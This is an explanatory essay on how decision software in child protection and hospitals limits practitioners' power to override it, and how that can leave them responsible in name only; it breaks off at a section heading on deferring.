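# Control and nominal responsibility when decision software limits a practitioner's power to override it

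## What it means to be responsible in name only

Social workers, doctors, nurses and other professionals often answer for decisions they make with software. A scored form or computer program turns the facts of a case into an assessment and a recommended action, and the professional signs the result. Rules in the software, or in the organisation that requires it, may limit how far the professional can depart from that result or forbid any departure. The professional can then have nominal responsibility, which is responsibility in name without the control that usually goes with it.

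Suppose a caseworker in a child protection department visits a family after a report of neglect. The caseworker fills in the department's risk form, and the software adds up the answers and returns a risk level of high. The caseworker thinks this is wrong, because a grandmother moved in last week and now looks after the children, and the form has no question that covers this. But the software doesn't let the caseworker change the level, and the case cannot go forward without a signature, so the caseworker signs.

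When a family is rated high risk, several people have had a part in the decision. The caseworker answers the questions on the form and signs it, and a supervisor approves the file. The department requires the form and decides what happens after a high rating. Someone else, perhaps years earlier and in another country, chose the questions and how many points each one carries.

### Decision-making technology

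In *Decision-making technologies*, a philosophy thesis about social welfare and health care, Wallace (2013) uses the title term for tools that supply information and also give the practitioner a presumptive assessment and an indicated course of action. The practitioner is the professional who uses the tool at the point of decision and deals with the person affected. Such a tool can be a paper checklist or an AI system that ranks cancer treatments. Wallace concedes that the term is slightly misleading, since a program that applies fixed rules makes no decision about the particular case.

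The main example from child protection is Structured Decision Making, a proprietary set of checklists and decision trees from the Children's Research Center, part of an American non-profit. In one decision tree, the practitioner considers whether a child is alone now, or will be within three days, in dangerous circumstances. If so, the practitioner is instructed to report the matter immediately, and if not, to go to the next question. A separate risk assessment scores factors that correlate strongly with later abuse or neglect.

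Health care has much smaller tools. CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke, gives points for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, diabetes and a previous stroke. The Canadian guidance that Wallace cites recommended the blood thinner warfarin for patients who scored two or more. The score does not stop a doctor from withholding warfarin because the patient is likely to bleed or is already dying of something else. Electronic health records can be much stricter. Some block a drug or dose that does not fit current best practice, and some require an extra test or approval before they process an order.

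Organisations have reasons to be strict. Wallace cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which statistical prediction was typically at least as accurate as clinicians' predictions; clinicians did better in only eight. Unaided judgement has also gone badly wrong. In New South Wales, a seven-year-old girl whom the inquiries call Ebony died of malnutrition in her parents' care. The child protection department had received 17 reports about her between 2005 and 2007, but none of its officers had seen her in the two years before she died. An official inquiry into the state's child protection services recommended a trial of Structured Decision Making and automatic alerts for steps that staff had missed.

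Wallace compares this with another death in the same state. David Iredale, aged 17, got lost in the bush and rang the emergency number. Two operators, prompted by their call-handling system, asked him at least 15 times for a street address or his whereabouts, and he died of dehydration before searchers found him. The coroner recommended giving operators the authority and training to override the system, whereas the inquiry into the other death called for technology that would constrain staff more.

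### Two directions of override

"Override" can mean opposite things in this field. A practitioner overrides the software by departing from its output. The developers of Structured Decision Making allow this, but say that the practitioner should document the reasons and a supervisor should approve them. A rule in the software can also override the practitioner, as when a health record system blocks a dose a doctor has entered. Many tools have built-in overrides, which are rules that replace the tool's own score or the practitioner's judgement, or that fix when and how far the practitioner may depart from the score.

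An agency that counts "overrides" may be counting cases where people overruled the software, cases where the software's rules blocked people's decisions, or both. The difference matters a great deal for responsibility, because a doctor who rejects the software's recommendation takes on a decision they could have left to it, while a doctor whose order the software refuses loses control of the decision.

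### Four senses of responsibility

The caseworker's signature is hard to interpret partly because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means that someone was a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a job. Legal responsibility, or liability, is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Moral responsibility has two layers. A person can be the author of an event, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. They can also deserve blame for it, which requires that they also fell short of a duty or of the care others could expect.

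A practitioner can easily be responsible in one sense but not in another. The caseworker is a cause of the rating and has the job of signing it, but neither fact settles whether the caseworker deserves blame if the rating does harm. Porter and colleagues make the general point that causal and role responsibility are at most necessary for blame or liability. An investigator who has found the person whose job it was to check therefore still has to determine whether that person is to blame or liable.

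Porter and colleagues argue that software can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be legally or morally responsible. It cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and they do not count it as a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act differently. This view is old in computing. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, opens with a 1979 IBM slide stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. If that is right, "the computer decided" at best describes how a result came about, and some person or institution still has to answer for it.

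An organisation can create role responsibility simply by assigning a duty. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for a fair assignment: the duty should be clear, it should suit the context, the person should be able to carry it out with the means and support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to check a score that one has no power to change does poorly on the third criterion. Decision tools can also create the conflict described in the fourth. *Bias in child protection practice*, a practice paper from South Australia's Department for Child Protection, lists the Structured Decision Making tools, where they apply, among the things that must underpin all decision making. It also tells practitioners that they must make "defensible decisions" after careful consideration of each child. These duties can conflict when the tool's result differs from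 the conclusion a practitioner reaches after that consideration.

### Three conditions, and what a blocked override removes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, must have known or been able to consider what the action might lead to, and must have been free to choose how to act. Each condition can fail while the others hold, so it helps to apply them to the caseworker one at a time.

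The caseworker still contributes causally when the software blocks an override, at least in a weak sense. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The caseworker's answers and signature qualify, since the file could not have gone forward without them. The encyclopedia's stricter condition ties causation to influence over the event, and on its account blaming someone makes no sense if they could not have avoided the event by acting differently. On that reading, the caseworker contributed to the file but had hardly any influence on the level.

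The caseworker also still has the relevant knowledge, which makes the position especially uncomfortable. The caseworker knows about the grandmother and can foresee that the rating will mislead whoever reads it. Other practitioners have the opposite problem. The encyclopedia describes American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the probabilities were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The judges were free to disregard the score, since it was only a suggestion, but they lacked the knowledge to tell when they should.

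A blocked override removes one condition of responsibility, the freedom to act, but only over the choice of level. The caseworker cannot enter a different level but can still answer the questions honestly or dishonestly, write an objection in the notes, telephone the supervisor, or refuse to sign. Porter and colleagues insist on asking exactly what a person is supposed to be responsible *for*, which is useful here because a caseworker who had no freedom over the level may have had a fair amount over what happened next.

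Most limits do not make an override impossible, as a locked field does. A practitioner who must give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval can still override the software, but it takes more trouble. Porter and colleagues phrase their control condition as whether the person could "practically" have chosen otherwise, so applying it means judging how much extra work, delay or risk to a career makes a choice that exists on paper unavailable in practice. No formula settles this, and they accept that the answers will often be matters of degree.

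The Iredale inquest illustrates how responsibility can be divided between a system and its operators. One operator believed she needed a street address before she could ask for anything else. According to Wallace, the coroner treated the fixation on addresses as a failure of the system, because guidelines and training reinforced it and nobody had trained the operators to override the software. An override that staff have never learned to use gives them little control. Yet the coroner also found the responses of two operators deficient, and one of them admitted at the inquest that her mind had not been fully on the job, a lapse that the call-handling system does not explain.

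### What "nominal responsibility" means

Here, responsibility is nominal when a title, a signature or a rule gives it to someone who lacks the control or knowledge that would justify it. The term has no settled definition. Authors who write about the condition mostly use other words for it, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Responsibility is nominal when the grounds for it are missing. "Nominal" does not mean "small" here, as it does in "a nominal fine". A person with nominal responsibility may still lose a job or a licence, or face a court.

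Concern about nominal responsibility predates the current interest in AI. Friedman and Kahn (1992), in *Human agency and responsible computing*, already treated human agency as a matter for the design of computer systems. Wallace (2010), in *Practitioner accountability and decision-making technology*, which predates the thesis, defines accountability as acknowledging harm, making reparation and remedying the causes. This requires practitioners to be able to describe, explain and justify what they did. Wallace argues that risk assessment tools in child protection seriously impair this ability because practitioners must use them after limited training and the tools often operate "outside of their effective control". Practitioners must still account for their actions but can no longer do so adequately.

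Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes something closer to the ordinary sense of "in name only". Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for a process that runs automatically except that a human rubber-stamps the result. One example is a border police officer who receives a list of suspicious passengers from an algorithm. In theory the officer may ignore the list, but an EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that officers disregard the system's leads. The officer has hardly any control, even though no rule prevents an override. When such a system fails, the human operator may absorb the blame, which Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone".

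*Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that technology companies give no power to the reviewers they employ to check automated decisions, yet expect them to take on responsibility and authority. These reviewers receive strict instructions on how to label each decision.

*The Decision No One Authored*, an essay about people "nominally in charge" of what AI systems produce, comes closest to using the phrase literally. Unlike practitioners whose software limits their power to override it, these people keep full power to override the system. Others expect them to use that power, and they remain answerable for the result, but they never exercise judgement over the frame on which the decision rests. The essay calls this the answerability gap.

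The working definition fits Wallace's practitioners and Wagner's border guards fairly well, but it is harder to apply to the people in this essay. If they could have examined the frame and did not bother, their responsibility looks real but badly discharged. It looks nominal if the organisation arranged the work so that nobody in their position could question the frame. An observer who sees only that they never overrode anything cannot tell which case applies.

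### The four parties

Everyone who might share responsibility for the caseworker's rating falls into one of four groups, and people arguing about blame make mistakes when they confuse these groups.

The practitioner answers the questions, meets the family and signs. The supervisor approves the file and, in many agencies, has to approve any override. If the supervisor knows the family only through the form, the second signature can be as nominal as the first. Requiring two signatures can even weaken the responsibility each is meant to represent. Wallace reports research by Gillingham on child protection staff in Queensland, in which one practitioner said that workers came to believe the tool absolved them of responsibility, and that team leaders reinforced this belief by having to sign off on everything.

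The deploying organisation is the department or hospital that buys the tool, sets its thresholds, trains the staff and makes its use compulsory. It may itself be acting on orders. In New South Wales, for example, the state cabinet decided on the trial of Structured Decision Making. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as capable of moral as well as legal responsibility, though only in the weak sense that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members.

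The designer of a decision tool and the organisation that deploys it control different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, designers of automated decision systems settle in advance how decisions should go and rarely see the effect on the individuals concerned. A designer such as the Children's Research Center can recommend that a supervisor approve every override, but the recommendation binds a caseworker only once a department has adopted it. The two roles sometimes overlap, since a department that moves a cut-off score is doing some of the designing itself.

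In the case of the family with the grandmother, the caseworker knows about her but has no control over the level, and the people who could change the rule have never heard of her. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of many hands. The encyclopedia's standard illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, killing three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to the first accident reports, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. The encyclopedia does not conclude that nobody was responsible, since many of the people involved could have acted differently. The difficulty is working out which of them should answer, and for what.

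## How software limits or blocks an override

In California's version of the Structured Decision Making risk assessment, caseworkers can raise a family's risk level but cannot lower it. The assessment sorts families into low, moderate, high and very high risk, according to how likely they are to return to the child protection service over new allegations in the next 12 to 24 months. A caseworker who disagrees with the level still has some choices, which depend on how the software turns the caseworker's answers into a recommendation.

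### From answers to a decision

California requires the assessment whenever an investigation confirms an allegation or ends without a clear finding. The caseworker completes it within 30 days of first meeting the family, before deciding whether to open a case. By then the caseworker has done a separate safety assessment, which covers immediate danger to the children.

The risk assessment starts with fixed questions, each worth a set number of points. Some answers come from records, such as whether the family has a history of abuse or neglect. Others depend on the caseworker's judgement, guided by written definitions. The points go into one total for neglect and another for abuse, and each total corresponds to a risk level. The higher of the two levels becomes the scored risk level.

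The caseworker then checks for four "policy overrides" built into the tool, conditions the agency considers so serious that the family counts as very high risk whatever its score. *Reunification Reassessment* (2023), California's guide to the related tool for families whose children are in care, lists four such conditions: sexual abuse by someone who still has access to the child, deliberate injury to an infant, deliberate injury serious enough to need medical treatment, and the death of a sibling from abuse or neglect. The override takes effect when the caseworker marks a condition as present and a supervisor approves.

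With a "discretionary override", by contrast, the caseworker overrules the score because they know of something that affects the risk and that the questions do not cover. The override raises the level by only one step, and the caseworker must give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. The final level is the highest of the scored, policy and discretionary levels, so the caseworker cannot lower it at this stage.

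The software combines the final risk level with the result of the safety assessment and displays a recommended response. If the children are safe, it recommends closing the referral when the risk is low or moderate, and referring the family to services or opening a case when the risk is high or very high. If the children are unsafe, or safe only because of a safety plan, it recommends opening a case at every risk level. The caseworker then enters what will actually happen and explains any difference from the recommendation.

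### Two families

Suppose a family scores low, but the caseworker thinks the risk is high. The children are safe for now, and none of the four policy conditions applies. The caseworker can write out the reasons, get approval and raise the level to moderate, but not to high, because this override can raise it by only one level. If a policy condition did apply, the level would go straight to very high, so neither route lets the caseworker record the risk as high.

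When the children are safe, the one permitted step, from low to moderate risk, doesn't change the recommendation, because the software recommends closing the referral at both levels. Only a step from moderate to high would change it. The caseworker can still open a case by entering that as the actual outcome and explaining why. California's example of an explanation, an unresolved safety threat, doesn't fit a family whose children are safe, so the caseworker would have to write a different one. Once the case is open, the risk level sets how often staff should visit. For example, the guideline in the South Australia Department for Child Protection's *Risk Reassessment Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021) is one face-to-face contact a month at low risk, two at moderate and three at high or very high.

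Suppose the family with the grandmother lives in California and scores high, but the caseworker thinks the risk is low. The caseworker can't use an override to lower the risk level, but can decline to open a case and explain why they didn't follow the recommendation. California's examples of explanations are that the family refused voluntary services and nobody will take the matter to court, or that community services are already helping. Neither is a claim that the score is wrong, but since these are only examples, a caseworker could presumably write that the grandmother's arrival has made the children safer.

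The caseworker keeps considerable control over what happens to this family now, so responsibility for opening or closing the case is largely real. Responsibility for the risk level is close to nominal if the caseworker answered the questions honestly. The level can also have effects long after the caseworker has discounted it. If the children later go into care, the first item in the reunification reassessment is the final risk level from the most recent investigation, so a "high" that the caseworker had no power to correct counts towards the new score.

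### Where the one-way rule comes from

California lets caseworkers lower the risk level later. For families whose children live at home, staff reassess the risk at least every six months, and the caseworker can then move the level one step up or down with a supervisor's approval. Moving it from high to moderate changes the recommendation from keeping the case open to closing it, provided no safety threats remain. The state says it allows a lower level at reassessment because the caseworker knows the family well after at least six months.

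*Reunification Reassessment* gives caseworkers the same one-step override in both directions and also lets them correct the rating of a parent's visits to a child in care. Its example is a parent who made 64% of the planned visits, one percentage point short of the "routine" band, and missed the rest because of documented medical emergencies.

The one-way rule is defensible at the first assessment because a caseworker who has known a family for less than a month may be too easily reassured, and a wrongly lowered level could leave a child in danger. Other agencies that use related tools have decided differently. The North Carolina health department's *SDM Risk Assessment Policy & Procedures Manual* (2025) lets caseworkers move the level one step up or down at the first assessment, but only "in exceptional cases" and with a supervisor's written approval. In South Australia, staff reassess every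 60 days and can lower the level then, so they need not have known the family for six months.

The scoring method therefore doesn't require a one-way rule, so someone chose to impose it. Caseworkers in North Carolina can lower a risk rating they think is too high, which caseworkers in California can't do. An agency can also do without risk ratings. Queensland Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making* policy, in operation since April 2025, includes a safety assessment and two assessments of strengths and needs, but no tool that assigns a risk level.

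Some organisations give practitioners no power to overrule the score. OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022) describes how probation officers in Orange County, California, use a scored tool to decide on detention. The department instructs officers to trust the result and to ask a supervisor when they have questions. Only the intake supervisor, the administrator in charge or a division director can overrule the tool, and some kinds of case require detention "without exception".

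### Control through the answers

Caseworkers can also affect the level through the answers they enter. This control is much less visible than an override because an ordinary answer needs no written reasons or separate approval.

North Carolina's form prints the points beside each answer. A neglect total of two to four means moderate risk, and five or more means high risk. Suppose a family is being assessed for neglect, had one earlier assessment, within the past year, and has a child under two. The mother was abused as a child and has been drinking in recent months. Each of these five facts adds one point, so if nothing else scores, the total is five and the risk level is high.

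However, caseworkers add the point for drinking only if the drinking affects how the family functions, and under the definition they must leave it out when the effect is minimal. If a caseworker judges the effect minimal, the family gets a total of four and a moderate rating. That judgement changes the family's rating as much as a discretionary override would. A supervisor still signs the final level but sees an ordinary score.

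If the caseworker answers the form honestly, the grandmother's help cannot lower the family's score. North Carolina's definitions count an adult who lives in the home and shares the care of the children as part of the household, so the grandmother's own history can add points, for instance if she was abused as a child. The only negative score on the form is for a family with no earlier assessments.

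Missing information affects the score too. If a caseworker in North Carolina cannot find the answer to a question, NC DHHS has them enter zero and record why. On most questions, zero is also the score for having no problem, so a family that hides a drinking problem can get the same total as a family without one. In California's reunification tool, by contrast, the caseworker must enter "high" if nobody completed the original risk assessment.

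Caseworkers can also change the risk level by accident. According to Los Angeles County's child protection department (DCFS), the most common mistake with the risk assessment is completing it for the wrong household. This often produces a low or moderate level for a family that the department should be following up.

Some practitioners deliberately adjust their answers to get the score they want. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015), a dissertation on standardised tools in child welfare, cites a 2000 study in which Illinois caseworkers inflated risk scores to get services for their clients. *The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compares how two American states used the Structured Decision Making risk assessment. In one state, the score decided what happened to a family and managers discouraged clinical judgement. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, some caseworkers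 there raised or lowered scores until the result matched what they thought should happen.

The evidence is strongest where money depends on the score. The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool assesses children's mental health needs. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of a child welfare agency, reports that the responsible state department also came to use CANS to calculate payments to foster parents, with higher needs bringing higher pay. Staff brought up this use in 17 interviews (85%). *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that caseworkers manipulated CANS data to raise the payments, partly because good foster homes were scarce and the caseworkers wanted to keep children in their current homes. Experienced caseworkers showed newcomers how to do this without attracting attention.

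These are mostly interview studies, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Not every adjustment is dishonest. *In defence of actuarialism*, a study of risk decisions in social work, found that practitioners' subjective judgement played a part in raising risk levels, and questions like the one about drinking inevitably leave room for judgement. But resolving a doubtful answer is clearly different from entering a false one. A caseworker who enters a false answer controls the risk level and has real responsibility for it, even though the level appears in the file as the tool's result.

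### Predictive models that preset the decision

Predictive risk models leave practitioners much less control over the inputs because they take most of their data from government databases. They are AI systems in the broad sense, trained on past records to estimate how likely a future event is. The first one used in child welfare was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used it when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as designed "to support, not replace, professional judgment".

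According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), a call screener checks the report, adds any other relevant household members and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects no investigation. Supervisors can overrule either default, and the county says they regularly do.

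A preselected choice is weaker than a block. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) notes that the high-risk preset did not oblige anyone to investigate, although the county used to call it an "auto screen-in". Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed it 61% of the time. Still, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Their office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

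Screeners also know less about this tool than a caseworker knows about a paper form. The original model drew on 800 pieces of administrative data, and staff did not know which ones affected the score or by how much. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it reached its scores. Under the high-risk protocol, screeners do not even see the score, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20. This limits what they know more than what they are free to do.

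A similar model in Douglas County, Colorado, imposes no limit of this kind. It uses 460 predictors to calculate a score from 1 to 20, which is displayed to a team of caseworkers, who then decide whether to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. The team could see the score in some of these meetings, but the researchers found only two instances of caseworkers changing a decision because of a high score. The county had only recently introduced the tool, so staff may since have come to rely on it more. The teams studied, however, had real control over their decisions and would have had trouble blaming the score for them.

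### Stops, missing options and deadlines

Hospital software often limits doctors when they place an order. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, distinguish soft stops from hard stops. A soft stop gives a warning that the doctor usually only has to acknowledge before going on. A hard stop prevents the doctor from going on, or allows it only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist or specialist. Well-designed hard stops have been better at changing unsafe plans, but those that require a call also transfer part of the decision to the pharmacist or specialist.

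Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* (Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger, 2020) applies "hard stop" both to an alert that a doctor can click past and to a block that sends the doctor to the laboratory director. Under Feldman and colleagues' definitions, the alert is a soft stop. The "hard stops" that a hospital reports may therefore leave its doctors with very different amounts of control.

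Software can also remove an option before anyone asks for it. In three of the studies that Lewkowicz and colleagues reviewed, hospitals took some tests or orders off the ordering screen or off doctors' lists of preferred tests. Other hospitals set rules that prevent anyone from ordering the same test twice within a given period. Unlike a hard stop, which shows doctors that an order has been blocked, removing a test from the screen may leave them unaware that anyone has made a decision about it.

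Forms with fixed answers have a similar effect in child protection. One supervisor in the CANS case study said of foster parents who stand by a child whatever happens, "You can't put that in CANS". The missing question about the grandmother limits practitioners in the same way.

With a time-limited veto, the system acts unless a person stops it before a deadline. Some air-defence systems can work like this in automatic mode, firing at a target unless the operator cancels in time. A short deadline can leave a person with little control even if they have full authority to stop the system. The border guards Wagner describes face much the same problem without any formal deadline.

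The most direct conflict occurs when automation acts against what the operator is doing at that moment. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, flight-control software pushed the nose down while the pilots were pulling it up. In such a conflict, the operator has to work out what the automation is doing, and how to stop it, while it is still acting.

### Comparing the limits

Limits on overrides differ in whether the user overrides the software or the software overrides the user, how large a change is possible, whose approval the change needs, how much time there is to make it, how much it burdens the user, and whether anyone can see it.

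| Form | Who overrides whom | Size | Approval | Time | Cost to the user | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy override, California | Rule overrides score and caseworker, upward | To very high from any level | Supervisor | During the assessment | Marking a condition as present | On the form |
| Discretionary override, California, first assessment | Caseworker overrides score, upward only | One level | Supervisor | Within 30 days of first meeting | Written reasons | On the form |
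| Discretionary override, California, reassessment | Caseworker overrides score, up or down | One level | Supervisor | At reviews, at least every six months | A stated reason | On the form |
| Departure from recommended response, California | Caseworker overrides recommendation, either way | The whole decision | None specified | When opening or closing the case | An explanation | On the form |
| Adjusted answers | Caseworker overrides score, up or down | As far as the points allow | None for the answer itself | While completing the form | Little effort, but dishonest if the answer is false | Looks like an ordinary score |
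| Preselected decision, Allegheny County | Supervisor overrides software's choice, either way | The whole screening decision | Supervisor | At intake | Extra work | Choice visible, high scores hidden |
| Soft stop | Clinician overrides warning | The whole order | None | Usually no deadline | A click, sometimes a reason | Warning on screen |
| Hard stop | Software overrides clinician | The whole order | Pharmacist or specialist, or no way through | Until the outside step is complete | A call or consultation | Refusal on screen |
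| Removed option | Software overrides clinician in advance | One test or order | Varies | Permanent or for a set period | Finding another route | Nothing on screen |
| Time-limited veto | Operator overrides system | The whole action | None | Often seconds | Constant attention | Depends on the display |
| Automation against input | System overrides operator | Direct control of the machine | None | While the system acts | Effort to counteract it | Cause may be unclear |

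A limit that looks stricter can leave a practitioner with more control. A doctor who can lift a hard stop with one call to a pharmacist may get exactly the order they wanted, while the caseworker with the low-scoring family can follow every step of the discretionary override and still not reach the level they think is right.

In child protection, raising a family's risk level from moderate to high through California's discretionary override requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval. Changing a single answer in the assessment can sometimes have the same effect, and it is easier to do and harder to detect. If an agency makes it harder to disagree openly but doesn't check the answers, it gives caseworkers a reason to disagree secretly. Bosk and Feely's findings in the stricter state are consistent with this, although other differences between the two states may also have contributed.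 When caseworkers do this, the agency also loses information, because its records show agreement with a result the caseworker rejected.

People can also follow a default that nobody meant to set. In one hospital study reviewed by Lewkowicz and colleagues, an unplanned change to the ordering software preselected a more detailed blood count instead of the standard one. No rule required the detailed test, but costs rose by an average of $293 a day.

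## What practitioners do when overriding is hard, costly or blocked

Making overrides harder changes what practitioners do, sometimes a great deal. It doesn't necessarily improve their decisions, because a practitioner who gives up on an override may have been right to attempt it.

### A hospital trial that ended early

The blood thinner warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Ordering software commonly warns doctors about the combination, but doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues therefore tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers deliberately made certifying inconvenient.

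The trial, published in 2010, ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the university's hospitals, these clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, 342 of which triggered alerts.

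The researchers counted a "desired response" when the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. The odds of reordering the drug were about an eighth of those under standard practice (adjusted odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that giving other patients only the standard protection would be unethical.

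The "desired response" measures compliance. Giving up the combination counted as a success even if the patient needed both drugs, as some patients do, including some with HIV. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a block changes prescribing, but it doesn't measure how often the change was right.

It also shows that an inconvenient block can leave clinicians with a good deal of control. They reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts, so anyone willing to take the trouble could get past the block. A clinician who knew that a patient needed both drugs and gave up anyway would bear some real responsibility for the delay, although the block was deliberately made inconvenient so that people would give up.

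### Hard stops, soft stops and workarounds

A team at Yale University reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, and most found improvements in what the hospital was trying to change. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes the four studies that compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew patient restraint orders, both kinds of alert worked better than none, and there was no difference between them.

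None of the studies compared how many patients came to harm under each kind of alert. The case for preferring hard stops therefore rested on what clinicians ordered and, in one study, on money saved by preventing duplicate laboratory tests.

Ten of the 32 studies reported what users thought, and in three of these, users disliked the hard stops and found ways around them. In the first, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but the doctors avoided the template and the records did not improve. In the second, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory notes.

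Caseworkers who adjust their answers to get the score they want do much the same thing. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a bulletin on medication safety, recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce the risk of workarounds. The Yale team also found that hospitals with better acceptance attributed it to user involvement and quick responses to complaints.

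Later research has not filled the gap on patient harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only 11 reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Improvements in prescribing were less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). Most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria.

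### When dismissing an alert is right

Clinicians can have good reason to dismiss most warnings, so a hospital may be making a mistake if it concludes that they are careless and takes the choice away. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts, usually pharmacists or physicians, checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

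Two of these studies found very different rates of sound overrides. In an intensive care unit, clinicians overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and the experts approved 88.8% of these overrides. In a study of outpatients, clinicians overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for people with poor kidney function, and the experts approved only 29.4%. Clinicians were right to dismiss about 83 of every 100 alerts in intensive care, but only about 23 of every 100 in the kidney study. A hard stop on these alerts would mostly have blocked sound decisions in intensive care and bad ones in the kidney study.

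However, each study set its own criteria for an "appropriate" override. For alerts about two drugs interacting, the share of overrides judged appropriate ran from 0% to 95%, and the differing criteria probably explain part of that range. Experts often accepted a reason such as "will monitor", which is a promise about later care. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

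A high override rate is therefore weak evidence about whether practitioners are using their judgement, because they may be dismissing everything without considering it or correctly rejecting a badly tuned system. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because people often follow software they are free to overrule.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

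Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a caseworker might overlook signs of danger because the system gave a family a low risk score.

Researchers disagree about why people follow wrong advice from software. Some think people use the output as a shortcut to avoid the effort of checking, while others think they trust the software more than its record warrants. These explanations suggest different remedies. A practitioner who is saving effort needs contrary evidence to be easy to find, while one who trusts too much needs to know how often the tool is wrong. One set of experiments, by Linda Skitka and colleagues, found only a fairly weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following their wrong advice.

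Professional experience does not reliably protect practitioners from errors when they use decision software. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the software. In an earlier study of pilots, however, the experienced ones made more errors of omission.

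*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found similar effects in an online experiment in which trained pathology experts made routine diagnostic judgements with and without AI support. Their answers shifted towards the AI's suggestions. They relied on the suggestions more under time pressure and also when they felt confident in their decisions, so a practitioner's confidence may be a poor safeguard.

This influence may not show up in accuracy figures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI assistance, measuring separately how well people could tell cases apart and how much evidence they required before giving a positive answer. Recommendations led people to require less evidence, although their overall performance stayed the same. A standard of evidence that shifts with the software's recommendations is a serious weakness in someone whose job is to catch its mistakes.

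The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### When deferring is the practitioner's fault

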